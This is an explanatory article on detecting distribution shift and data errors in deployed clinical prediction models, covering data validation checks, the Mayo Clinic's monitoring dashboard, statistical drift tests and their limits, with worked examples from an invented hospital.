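# Automated drift detection and human review as safeguards for deployed models

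## What can go wrong after a model is deployed

A predictive model estimates the chance of an outcome from what is known about a case. Hospitals use such models to identify patients who may soon need intensive care, and family doctors use them to estimate a person's risk of heart disease. Developers fit the model to past records, test it on other past records and, if it does well enough, deploy it, which means releasing it into everyday use. After deployment, the model often stays the same while the patients, the treatments and the computer systems that supply its data keep changing.

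In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital had to switch off a widely used alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because it was firing without good cause. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to COVID-19, which had changed who was in the hospital and what a fever meant. A model that starts to miss more patients may go unnoticed, unlike an alert that fires too often, and few developers plan for that. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found that only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release.

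### An invented hospital, and four measures

The arithmetic from here on uses a made-up example. A model scores 1,000 hospital patients a week for the risk that they will deteriorate, meaning that they become ill enough to need urgent treatment. In a normal week, 50 patients deteriorate. The model flags 100 patients for the staff's attention, including 40 of those 50.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision, which medical papers usually call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, here 40 of 100, or 40%.

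Suppose a laboratory feed breaks and the software fills the gaps with normal values. The wards still receive 100 flags a week, but the model catches only 30 of the 50 patients who deteriorate, ten fewer than before. Sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, and precision from 40% to 30%.

Two other measures use the risk scores themselves. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model scores a random patient who deteriorates above a random patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, of the patients to whom the model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should deteriorate. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted risk from a well-calibrated model would not change it, even though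 the predictions would then be too low and many patients would fall below the level at which staff would act.

Calibration can also worsen in real models while the AUROC barely changes. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four models in use at one large healthcare organisation. One of them, much like the invented model, predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. In its first six months, its AUROC went from 0.82 to 0.81, while its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. The slope is 1 for a well-calibrated model and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme. By the time the AUROC had fallen to 0.78, the slope had reached 0.71, so anyone monitoring only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late.

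### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. Shifts are usually classified using the following notation. X stands for the inputs (age, blood pressure, test results) and Y for the outcome. P(X) is how common each combination of inputs is, and P(Y) is how common the outcome is. P(Y|X), "the probability of Y given X", is the chance of the outcome for a patient with particular inputs.

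**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. The risk for an 80-year-old with a given set of test results hasn't changed, but there are more 80-year-olds among the patients. The model can still do worse because its training data included few patients that old.

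**Label shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y), how patients with a given outcome look, stays the same. Dolin and colleagues use flu season as their example. People with flu look much the same in January as in June, but there are many more of them in January.

When fewer patients deteriorate, the model's AUROC usually changes little, but its precision falls. Suppose that in a quiet month only 25 of the invented hospital's 1,000 patients deteriorate each week, down from 50. With sensitivity still at 80%, the model catches 20 of them. It used to flag 60 of the 950 patients who stayed well, about 6%, and at that rate it now flags 62 of 975. So 20 of its 82 flags are right, and precision has dropped from 40% to 24% even though the model flags the same share of each group as before.

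Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, compared the 2016 and 2020 values of a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than five million people. The share of veterans who died or were admitted to hospital within 90 days fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The AUROC was stable, and in both years the tenth of patients with the highest scores contained about 48% of those cases. But precision in that top tenth fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The rarer outcome accounts for nearly all of the drop: 48% of 3.0% is 1.4% of all patients, or about 14 in every 100 flagged. Label shift was not the only change, since 19 of the inputs had also shifted, many of them related to clinic visits, telehealth and hospital stays.

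**Concept shift**, which many papers call concept drift, is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the same inputs now correspond to a different probability of the outcome. The supplement to Finlayson and colleagues' letter describes an English heart-risk model whose predictions drifted out of calibration over the years, most plausibly because so many people had started taking statins, which lower cholesterol. COVID-19 vaccines changed risk more quickly. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* points out that a model trained on unvaccinated patients would badly overestimate the risk of death once most people had been vaccinated.

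These types of shift overlap. In the quiet month above, a flagged patient's chance of deteriorating fell from 40% to 24%, so label shift changes P(Y|X) too. The term "concept shift" is most useful for changes that can't be explained just by the outcome becoming more or less common, because rescaling the predicted probabilities may be enough when only the outcome's frequency changes. Several shifts can also happen at once, and Butler and colleagues hold that in healthcare these mixed shifts are more common than pure ones. For example, vaccination made COVID-19 rarer and also less deadly for those who caught it.

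### Data errors

All three shifts are changes in the world. A data error, such as the broken laboratory feed, is instead a fault in recording, coding or transferring data, so the model receives incorrect information.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish between the true value of an input and its recorded value. Their running example is a music streaming service with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. One week the recorded listening time drops. People may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or two database tables may have failed to join, so the software wrote zeros for users whose listening hasn't changed. The recorded inputs can change in the same way in both cases, but the first may call for retraining the model and the second for fixing the join.

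Guessing the wrong cause can lead to a poor estimate of the model's performance. Leest and colleagues simulated a real change in behaviour and a failed join, and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, in each case. A standard method that assumes the population has changed was off by 0.01 when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the join had failed. In the second case, assuming that nothing had happened gave a smaller error of 0.09.

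*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), which reports the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator, classifies changes in measurement as covariate shift rather than as a separate category. In one of its cases, a software update to mammography equipment slightly altered the images read by an AI breast-screening system. The number of women recalled for further tests tripled, though neither the women nor the model had changed. Calling this covariate shift is defensible because the recorded inputs changed. But covariate shift should leave P(Y|X) unchanged, and here the same pixel values no longer meant the same thing. A recording problem can therefore look like concept shift in the data, and statistics alone may not tell them apart.

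A change in how data is recorded can cause a model much the same problem as data entry errors, even when nobody has made a mistake. When American hospitals moved from one international list of diagnosis codes (ICD-9) to the next (ICD-10), one diagnostic category in six abruptly changed in frequency by more than 20%, according to a study of 18 million adults that Finlayson and colleagues cite in their supplement.

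In Kopanitsa's four models, loss of calibration was associated far more strongly with missing inputs than with changes in patient demographics. For the intensive-care model, the standardised coefficients were −0.42 and −0.05, where zero means no association. Late-arriving data was also associated with loss of calibration in three of the four models. The evidence comes from one organisation, and an association does not prove a cause, but it is a reason to check the data pipeline before attributing the problem to changes in the patient population.

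A data error can also be a single bad value. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) warn in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* that one extreme laboratory result or one unreadable image can produce a confident wrong prediction. This can happen without any change in the overall distribution.

### Speed, reach and harm

Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that an abrupt shift becomes apparent within days or weeks, while a gradual one might take five to ten years. New guidelines and devices tend to produce abrupt shifts, and an ageing population tends to produce gradual ones. Some shifts, such as flu, recur every year. Kolla and colleagues found no significant loss of performance between the 2016 and 2018 versions of the veterans' score, but a marked loss with the pandemic. Stable performance over a couple of years is therefore weak evidence about how a model will perform next.

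A shift may also affect only some patients. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* describes a tool for detecting diabetic eye disease that passes its tests on a broad mix of patients and cameras but is then used mainly in hospitals with poorer imaging. If the tool was always weaker on such images, its real performance will be below the advertised figure, and the attribute that matters may be one that nobody records. An overall average can hide a failure confined to one group. Suppose the invented hospital's fault affected a single ward with 12 of the 50 deteriorating patients, of whom the model caught 10 before the fault and none after it. The overall sensitivity of 60% would then be an average of 79% everywhere else and zero on that ward.

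Plenty of shifts do no harm at all. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, tested six models from two German hospitals on later years of data, the pandemic included. The AUROC did not change significantly in any of them. Calibration moved for sepsis and delirium, but when the researchers weighed the benefit of right alerts against the cost of mistaken ones, the models were as useful as before. The researchers were judging their own models on past records, so the result deserves some caution. A Dutch-style stress test of the idea comes from live use elsewhere: 

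a hospital in the Netherlands followed a tool that predicts blood-culture results for a year. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* reports that its performance held steady, although 328 of the patients had COVID-19 and the tool had never learned from a single such case.

A change in the data is worth catching only if it is a harmful shift, meaning one that lowers the model's performance by more than a stated tolerance. For example, if a hospital will accept a loss of 10 percentage points in sensitivity, a fall from 80% to 76% is acceptable but a fall to 60% is not. A warning when performance has not fallen is a false alarm.

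Setting the tolerance is a matter of judgement. Dolin and colleagues would base it on what makes a difference to patients. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, bases it on sampling noise. With 1,280 test cases, it counts a shift as harmful only if accuracy falls by more than about 4.8 points, since a smaller drop could be due to chance. The two criteria can disagree badly, because a test with millions of cases can detect a trivial drop and one with a few dozen may miss a dangerous one.

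A shift in the data can create more work for staff even when every prediction remains sound. If the hospital starts admitting older patients, the model might flag 150 people a week instead of 100 and be right about each one's risk, but the nurses would still have 50% more calls to make.

### The safeguards

Six safeguards are in common use or under discussion. Data checks establish whether incoming records are complete, plausible and on time. Input tests use statistics to judge whether P(X) has changed, so they cannot detect a pure concept shift. Performance tracking compares predictions with outcomes once the outcomes are known. In case review, a person looks at one case with the model's output and can overrule the output before anyone acts on it. In an audit, experts re-examine a sample of cases to estimate how often the model is wrong. Post-market rules place legal duties on those who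 make or use a model that is already on sale.

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, found that monitoring is widely recommended, but that standards are still incomplete for when to act, how often to check, and who is accountable for the result.

The safeguards differ mainly in whether an automated monitor or a person reviews the cases. A monitor can cover all 1,000 patients every week, but it has only the recorded data. If the record contains a normal laboratory value that nobody measured, the monitor cannot check it against another source. A nurse at the bedside can see that the patient is grey and sweating, or that the oxygen probe has slipped off a finger, even if the record shows neither.

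The nurse sees too few patients to notice the fault. If the hospital's 1,000 patients are spread evenly over 20 wards, a fault that causes ten extra missed patients a week adds an average of one per ward every two weeks. Ten patients across the hospital deteriorate unflagged even in a normal week, so one more on a given ward would look like bad luck.

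## Checking the data feed

The simplest automated safeguard compares each batch of incoming records with a description of what the records should look like. It doesn't require outcomes, so it can run before the model makes any predictions. Kopanitsa notes that a hospital may wait days or weeks for confirmed sepsis diagnoses, whereas missing or late data are visible immediately.

Some hospitals used to skip even this step. In an interview for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an informatics chief at a major academic medical centre recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything". *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework Stanford Health Care now uses, which treats "system integrity" separately from the model's performance. System integrity covers downtime,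 software errors and the side effects of changes to other hospital systems.

### What each check catches

A format check tests whether each field has the expected name, type and structure. It catches a renamed column, or the word "pending" where a laboratory result should be. Faults like these often stop the model, so someone would probably notice them anyway.

A range check looks for values that cannot be true. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) reports many such values in the training data for CHARTwatch, a model that predicts deterioration on the general medical ward of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, including a body temperature of 6932 °C and a systolic blood pressure of 16,070. The developers trimmed every measurement to the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles, which for temperature is 34.8 to 38.3 °C. This keeps absurd values out of the model,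 but if trimming moves a value to the nearest limit, as it usually does, a typing error of 6932 and a real fever of 40 both reach the model as 38.3. A hospital that wants to find out where its typing errors come from has to count them before trimming.

The check for missing values compares the share of blanks in each field with the usual share. It has to run before the software fills in the blanks. At the invented hospital, a check run afterward would miss the broken laboratory feed because the records would look complete.

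Hospitals store drugs, tests and diagnoses as codes, and a code check looks for any that the model's software doesn't recognise. Software often ignores unknown codes without warning. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes a case at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which involved a fixed rule rather than a predictive model. The rule reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so their reminders continued, but patients who started later never triggered one. The daily number of reminders fell slowly as the second group replaced the first. One of the researchers discovered the fault by chance in February 2013,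 when the reminder failed to appear during a demonstration. By then the system had failed to issue about 9,800 reminders, though one patient could account for several.

An easy precaution is to make the software report any value it cannot translate. *From Raw Hospital Records to an AI-Ready Surveillance Dataset*, which describes a data pipeline at a Chinese district hospital, recommends stopping with an error at any such value. That pipeline prepares research data, so a halt does little harm. A model used on the wards may have to keep running while the software sends a warning to an engineer.

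A timeliness check compares the age of the data with a limit. CHARTwatch fetches new data every hour, and if that fails, it can use an earlier extract no more than three hours old. Without a limit, a model can keep producing normal-looking scores from yesterday's blood pressure readings.

Counting is the crudest check and among the most useful. The Chinese pipeline compares the number of rows going in with the number coming out, which exposed two bugs during development. For a live model, the first thing to count is predictions, since alerts are a poorer guide where they are rare. CHARTwatch had about 84 patients to score every hour, or roughly 2,000 predictions a day, so a day without predictions would mean that something had broken. It sent only 2.6 alerts on an average day and none on nearly one day in ten, so a day without alerts is little evidence of a fault.

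Where alerts are common, though, it helps to plot their number, because staff rarely report an alert that fails to appear. Users in Boston complained immediately when a software upgrade produced reminders to order a mammogram for a two-month-old boy, but nobody had complained about the missing thyroid reminders. After the thyroid failure was discovered, Wright and colleagues plotted the daily count of all 201 active alerts and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had failed for 850 days, apparently because someone had edited the wrong rule. They also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, of whom 24 had learned of malfunctions from users and only 6 from reviewing reports on the system. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but it suggests that many hospitals were relying on user reports, the method least likely to catch a missing alert.

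*Data Validation for Machine Learning* describes a Google system that runs such checks on several petabytes of data a day for hundreds of product teams. But someone has to set the limits for these checks, which is difficult. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, studied a large technology company that still had corrupted data despite its format and range checks. Its engineers had abandoned an earlier tool because they had to tune the alarm thresholds by hand.

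Many false alarms came from ordinary weekly patterns. A hospital would have the same problem because it does fewer planned operations and blood tests on Sundays, so comparing Sunday with Saturday or with the monthly average could raise an alarm every weekend. Shankar and colleagues instead compare each day with separate summaries of many earlier days, including weekends, and group related inputs so that one fault doesn't set off dozens of alarms. On average, the precision of their alarms was 2.1 times that of an earlier method.

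### Control Tower at the Mayo Clinic

*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) is an unusually frank account of how the Mayo Clinic's data science team ran such checks on a model called Control Tower. Since 2018 the model has estimated which inpatients at two hospitals in Rochester, Minnesota, need palliative care, which relieves the symptoms of serious illness. It had 126 features, or inputs, and hospital software called it about 80,000 times a day.

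Four team members took monthly turns checking a dashboard every Monday and Thursday. The Monday check was meant to catch anything that had gone wrong over the weekend, and the Thursday check left time for repairs before the next weekend. A check took 5 to 10 minutes if nothing was wrong.

The opening screen showed the distribution of risk scores on each of the past 14 days, with statistics comparing them to the scores on the training data. Another listed all 126 features, with how far each had moved from its training values and how much the model relied on it, so that the reader could start with the ones that mattered. Two screens plotted every feature and its share of missing values since the model's launch. A plot was red if the change from the training data was statistically significant and green if not. At the 5% level the team used, about six features would turn red by chance alone,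 so a red plot was only a reason to look closer. The last screen showed the number of daily calls to the model.

Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and doctors order a blood test for it when they suspect a heart attack. On the dashboard, the test seemed to be gradually disappearing. The statistics could show how fast the input was changing, but not whether fewer patients had chest pain, doctors had changed their habits or data was missing. The team traced the trend to the laboratory, which had adopted a new code for troponin. Patients were still having the test, but the new code was not in the training data, so the software did not count tests recorded under it. Much the same fault had occurred with amiodarone, but this time someone was monitoring the graph. The team linked the new code to the old feature, and their error log dates the repair to 30 July 2021.

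The log has 14 entries, from August 2019 to May 2023, and all except the troponin entry concern the systems around the model. A nightly database update made every call fail between 1:45 and 6:00 a.m. A server restarted on a schedule that the team hadn't been told about. In November 2022, a reorganised table of diagnosis codes broke one of the model's queries. Faust and colleagues compiled the log from emails between data scientists and IT staff, and describe it as a convenience sample. It therefore includes only faults that people emailed about, which may not be the most common ones, and leaves out any that everyone missed. The log also doesn't show how many of these problems the dashboard revealed.

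The team also agreed on what to tell the clinicians who used the scores, with a colour for each kind of message:

| Colour | Situation | Advice to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Everything works normally | None needed |
| Green | Minor change, such as a new screen layout | None needed |
| Yellow | Performance may have suffered, for example because scores are a day old | Use the tool at their own discretion |
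| Red | Serious error, for example a feature missing entirely | Stop using the tool until the team has fixed it |

Two readings a week leave long gaps. A fault that began just after Thursday's reading and produced no error message could affect some 320,000 calls before Monday. That delay may be tolerable for palliative care referrals but would not be at the invented hospital, where patients can deteriorate within hours. The Mayo team was planning automatic emails to cover the gaps.

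The dashboard also lacked outcome data. The team had planned to record which patients received palliative care, but other work took priority, so they monitored the stability of the risk scores instead. Over two years the average score rose by 0.005% a day, which they call functionally small. If they mean percentage points, the score rose by about 3.7 points, which is hard to dismiss in a model that gives most patients a risk near zero. Without outcome data, nobody could tell whether the patients had become sicker or the model had become less accurate.

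### Telling a data error from a real change

If Mayo's doctors really had been ordering fewer troponin tests, the graph could have looked the same, but linking two codes would not have helped, and the model might have needed retraining on the new practice. Retraining after a code change, however, would do harm. Faust and colleagues warn that a model that updated itself automatically could wrongly learn to treat the missing results as information about the patients.

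During CHARTwatch's silent trial in Toronto, when clinicians couldn't see its scores, the hospital switched to a more sensitive troponin test. Real results were still arriving, but on a different scale, so the developers had to convert them.

Even when engineers know the cause, they may not know how much damage it is doing. In October 2026 Leest and colleagues proposed estimating the damage without waiting for outcomes, by recreating the current fault in old data whose outcomes are already known. If the invented hospital's laboratory feed had broken just as its patients had become older, the method would work as follows.

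1. Take past records with known outcomes, from a period when the model worked well.
2. Measure the fault. If the software keeps a note of whether each laboratory result arrived, the hospital can see that, say, 40% of this week's patients have none.
3. Delete the laboratory results from a random 40% of the old records, and fill the gaps with the same normal values that the live software uses.
4. Adjust for the change in patients. If people over 80 make up 20% of the old records but 30% of this week's patients, count each of their old records 1.5 times and every other record 0.875 times.
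5. Run the model on the altered records and score it against the known outcomes. The result estimates how well the model is doing now.
6. Put the laboratory results back, keep the weights from step 4, and score the model again. The difference is the estimated gain from repairing the feed.

V(G, M) is the model's performance with population G and data pipeline M. E stands for present conditions and R for those in the old records. The gain from repairing fault j is V(G<sub>E</sub>, M<sub>E</sub>[j ← R]) − V(G<sub>E</sub>, M<sub>E</sub>), where [j ← R] means that only fault j returns to its old state. If the invented hospital estimated a sensitivity of 60% with the fault and 80% without it, the gain would be 20 percentage points.

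The weights in step 4 can use only data that the fault hasn't affected, such as age in this example. They also work only if patients of a given age are otherwise the same as before. If this week's 85-year-olds are sicker than last year's, counting last year's more often won't correct for the difference.

Leest and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of fault, including blank fields, out-of-date snapshots and changed code tables. On twelve benchmark datasets with missing-data faults, assuming nothing had changed gave an average error of 0.048 in the F1 score. Adjusting for the population alone reduced the error to 0.038, recreating the fault alone reduced it to 0.040, and doing both reduced it to 0.026. Doing both was usually the most accurate on the other datasets too, but for a model of loan defaults with missing data, assuming an unchanged F1 score worked better.

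The method may be most useful for deciding what to repair first. In a twelve-week simulation of the music streaming service with five overlapping faults, a failed join in week 6 affected a substantial share of subscribers, but repairing it would have gained little. A changed table of payment types mattered more. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. That fall would have happened even without the five faults.

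The researchers simulated all the faults in these experiments by damaging real datasets in ways they chose, and in the main experiments they gave the method a correct description of each fault. When they introduced four faults at once and described only some of them, the estimates got worse. They did not test what happens when engineers blame the wrong fault. In real incidents, engineers rarely start with a correct description. Mayo's team could have used the method to estimate the effect of the missing troponin results, but only after working out that a code had changed.

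### Values that are wrong but plausible

A record can be complete, on time and correctly coded but still contain a wrong value. If a clerk enters a weight of 150 pounds as 150 kilograms, the recorded weight is high but plausible. Staff at an American child welfare agency also received miscalculated risk scores that looked ordinary.

Other software can supply an answer that is correctly formatted but false. In another of the Boston cases, a service that sorted drugs into classes malfunctioned after a server restart and began reporting that no drug belonged to the antiplatelet class, which includes aspirin. An empty list is a valid format for an answer. The reminder system then recommended antiplatelet drugs to patients who were already taking them, producing almost 70,000 extra reminders in 19 days.

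Tighter limits would catch more of these errors but would also reject accurate readings from very ill patients, for whom the model matters most. The Toronto temperature limits of 34.8 and 38.3 °C are set to exclude about 2% of the training readings, and many of those must have been real fevers.

Some plausible errors at least change the average. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists new batches of reagent, the chemicals used in a test, among the things that can shift laboratory results. If one batch reads 5% too high, each result is believable but the hospital's average rises. If a laboratory swaps two patients' blood samples, the average doesn't change.

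## Testing whether the inputs have changed

A statistical test can detect a change like the one from the faulty reagent by comparing a recent sample of records with a reference sample from a period when the model worked well. The test doesn't require outcome data, so a hospital can run it on the day the records arrive.

The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution, p(x) = q(x). The test measures how far apart the samples are and calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would put them at least that far apart. A monitor with a 5% significance level raises an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05, so it also raises one in about 5% of tests when nothing has changed.

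### One feature at a time

For a number such as age, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. F<sub>p</sub>(z) is the share of reference patients whose value is z or lower, and F<sub>q</sub>(z) is the same share among recent patients. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any value of z:

Z = max<sub>z</sub> |F<sub>p</sub>(z) − F<sub>q</sub>(z)|

Suppose the share of the invented hospital's patients aged 80 or younger has fallen from 80% to 70%, and the gap is no wider at any other age. Then Z is 0.10. With 1,000 patients in each sample, chance produces a gap above 0.061 only 5% of the time, so the monitor raises an alarm. With 100 patients in each sample, the threshold is 0.19, and the monitor misses the same change. With a million, the threshold is 0.002, and almost any difference is statistically significant. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection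 of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, describes a team that ran KS tests on deployed supply-chain models and got highly significant results every time, though none of the changes mattered in practice.

For categories, such as the type of admission, the chi-square test compares counts:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

O is the number of patients in each category of each sample, and E is the number expected if both samples had the same mix. If emergencies rise from 700 of 1,000 patients to 750 of 1,000, E for emergencies is 725 in both samples and X² is 6.3. The 5% threshold for two categories is 3.84, so this change would also set off an alarm.

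Dolin and colleagues list about a dozen tests of this kind. They recommend the KS test for general use and the Anderson–Darling test where changes in rare, extreme values matter, as they often do with very ill patients. All the tests on their list assume that records are independent. A model that scores every inpatient each hour produces 24 nearly identical records per patient per day, and counting them as 24 patients will make almost any difference statistically significant. Using one record per patient avoids most of the problem.

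### 126 tests at once

On the Mayo Clinic's dashboard, an average of 126 × 0.05 = 6.3 features would turn red by chance at each reading. If the features are independent, the chance that none turns red is 0.95<sup>126</sup>, or about 0.2%, so an engineer who investigated every red plot would be doing so at almost every reading.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level α by the number of tests K. The monitor then raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, here 0.05/126, or about 0.0004. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, use the correction because it works however the features are related. It keeps the chance of a false alarm at each reading to 5% or less, but with two readings a week that still allows about five false alarms a year.

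The correction makes the test less sensitive. With 1,000 patients in each sample, the KS threshold rises from 0.061 to about 0.092. A gap of 0.08 in age would set off an alarm if age were the only feature tested, but not if it were one of 126. The correction also reduces only the false alarms that arise by chance. If the hospital has started admitting older patients, a large enough sample will set off the alarm whether or not the model performs well on them.

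### Many features together

Some faults change how features combine without changing the distribution of any single feature. Suppose a bad join attaches all the laboratory results to the wrong patients. The hospital's overall distributions of ages and kidney results stay the same, so 126 separate tests find no change, even though some healthy 20-year-olds now appear to have failing kidneys. *dashi* (2026), which presents software for examining dataset shift, warns that alerts on single features can miss changes in the joint distribution.

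Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It uses a similarity function κ, called a kernel, which is 1 for two identical records and close to 0 for two very different ones. Rabanser and colleagues use κ(x, x̃) = exp(−‖x − x̃‖²/σ), where ‖x − x̃‖ is the distance between the records and σ is the median distance in the pooled data. Then:

MMD² = (average κ between pairs of reference records) + (average κ between pairs of recent records) − 2 × (average κ between a reference record and a recent one)

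If the samples come from the same distribution, patients are as similar to those in the other sample as to those in their own, and MMD² is close to zero. To get a p-value, the monitor pools all the records, then repeatedly splits them at random into two new samples and recalculates MMD². The p-value is the share of random splits that give an MMD² at least as large as the original.

MMD can in principle detect any kind of change, but it needs a lot of data. Its power falls as the number of features grows, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size. Two samples of 1,000 already require about two million pairwise comparisons, and Rabanser and colleagues did not run MMD on larger samples.

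The more general test is not necessarily the more sensitive one. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (July 2026) compared drift tests in simulations with four sizes of shift. KS tests detected 30% of the smallest shifts, after an average of 7.4 days, and 90% of the largest, after 2 days. The standard version of MMD detected none at any size. The population stability index, which is popular with lenders, detected 40% of the smallest shifts but averaged 1.6 false positives, compared with 0.2 for KS.

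Another way to compare whole records, suggested by Rabanser and colleagues, is to train a second model to tell old records from new. If it does better than chance on records it has not seen, the inputs have changed. Unlike a p-value, the records it most confidently labels as new show an engineer what the change looks like.

### The model's own outputs

The deployed model already reduces each record to a risk score or a flag, so a monitor can test that one output instead of 126 features. This is called black-box shift detection because it doesn't require knowing how the model produces its output.

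*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces the method with an example about pneumonia. For months, a model that classifies chest X-rays predicts pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients. In January, it predicts pneumonia in 5%. The model has not changed, so its inputs must have. But the true rate may not be 5%, because the model makes mistakes.

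Under label shift, sick patients look the same as before and so do well ones, so the model flags the same share of each group. Only the sizes of the groups change. If π is the share of patients who deteriorate, then:

share flagged = (share of sick patients flagged) × π + (share of well patients flagged) × (1 − π)

At the invented hospital, the two shares are 80% and about 6.3%. In a normal week π is 5%, and the formula gives 10% flagged, or 100 patients. In the quiet month the model flagged 82 patients, or 8.2%. Solving 0.082 = 0.80π + 0.063(1 − π) gives a π of about 2.6%, close to the true 2.5%. The hospital can make this estimate without looking up any outcomes.

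Lipton and colleagues prove that the mix of outcomes has changed if and only if the mix of predictions has, provided that the shift is a pure label shift, every outcome in the new data also occurred in the old, and the model's outputs distinguish between the outcomes. A model that flagged 10% of sick patients and 10% of well ones would fail the last condition, because it would flag 10% of patients however many were sick. The model does not have to be accurate or well calibrated.

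Small changes are harder to detect in small samples. A chi-square test comparing 82 flags in 1,000 patients with 100 in 1,000 gives 1.96, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so a single week with this few flags would not set off an alarm. Comparing four such weeks with four normal ones would give about 7.8, which is above the threshold.

Rabanser and colleagues compared methods on handwritten digits and small photographs after adding noise, distorting the images or changing the mix of classes. Testing the model's outputs worked best overall, and it often worked even when the shift was not a label shift. One weakness they point out is that many different inputs lead to the same output, so the inputs can change while the outputs stay the same. The invented hospital's broken laboratory feed is an example. The wards received 100 flags a week both before and after the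 feed broke, so a test on the number of flags would not detect the change, even though the model missed ten more patients a week. A test on the full range of risk scores would have a better chance of detecting it.

### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested these methods on a real shift. They used 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. A model checked each image for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. The researchers tracked the model's AUROC and ran three MMD tests for shift, which compared summaries of the images, the model's outputs, and both together.

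For the COVID-19 experiment, the researchers repeatedly drew 500 images from a 30-day period and compared them with 500 from an earlier period, leaving a 30-day gap between the two. The AUROC stayed roughly level through the first wave. The combined test responded to the arrival of COVID-19 and to the end of the wave, but late. Some delay is built into the design because a 30-day window has to fill with new patients before it looks different. At the start of the pandemic, so few people came for X-rays that the researchers had to widen the windows to find 500 images.

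They then created their own shifts, with 4,000 images in each sample. To simulate a 10% increase in men, for instance, they drew 90% of the second sample in the usual way and the rest from men only. They raised the share in steps from 5% to 50% and repeated each step ten times. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%.

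The contrast is less stark in percentage points. Young adults made up 6% of patients, and the 5% increase took them to nearly 11%. Those over 65 made up 62%, and the 30% increase took them to about 73%, so the older group had to grow a little over twice as much. The researchers wondered whether rare groups are easier to detect, but inpatients, the largest class, were easier to detect than outpatients, and no explanation they found fitted all the results. The practical concern for a hospital is that a monitor may detect a change quickly in one group of patients and slowly in another.

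Sample size had a large effect on detection. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, however many men the researchers added. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once the added men made up 40% of the sample, which would take an evenly split population to 70% men. A big radiology service may produce 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one needs months. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found the same trade-off with aerial images. Larger windows made shifts easier to detect but delayed the decision, and a late decision may be of little use.

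### An alarm when performance has not fallen

Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect shifts in the data. But most hospitals want to know whether the model still works, and for them a shift matters only as a proxy for performance. By that standard, the COVID-19 alarm was false. A hospital that switched its model off in response would have lost a tool that, judging by its AUROC, was working as well as before.

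The evidence that performance held is imperfect. Software extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports, and a change in how radiologists wrote during the pandemic could have affected its accuracy. None of the 14 findings was COVID-19, so the AUROC could not show whether the model handled the new disease sensibly. Averaging across findings can also hide changes in individual ones. When the researchers changed the mix of hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings moved more, though noisily.

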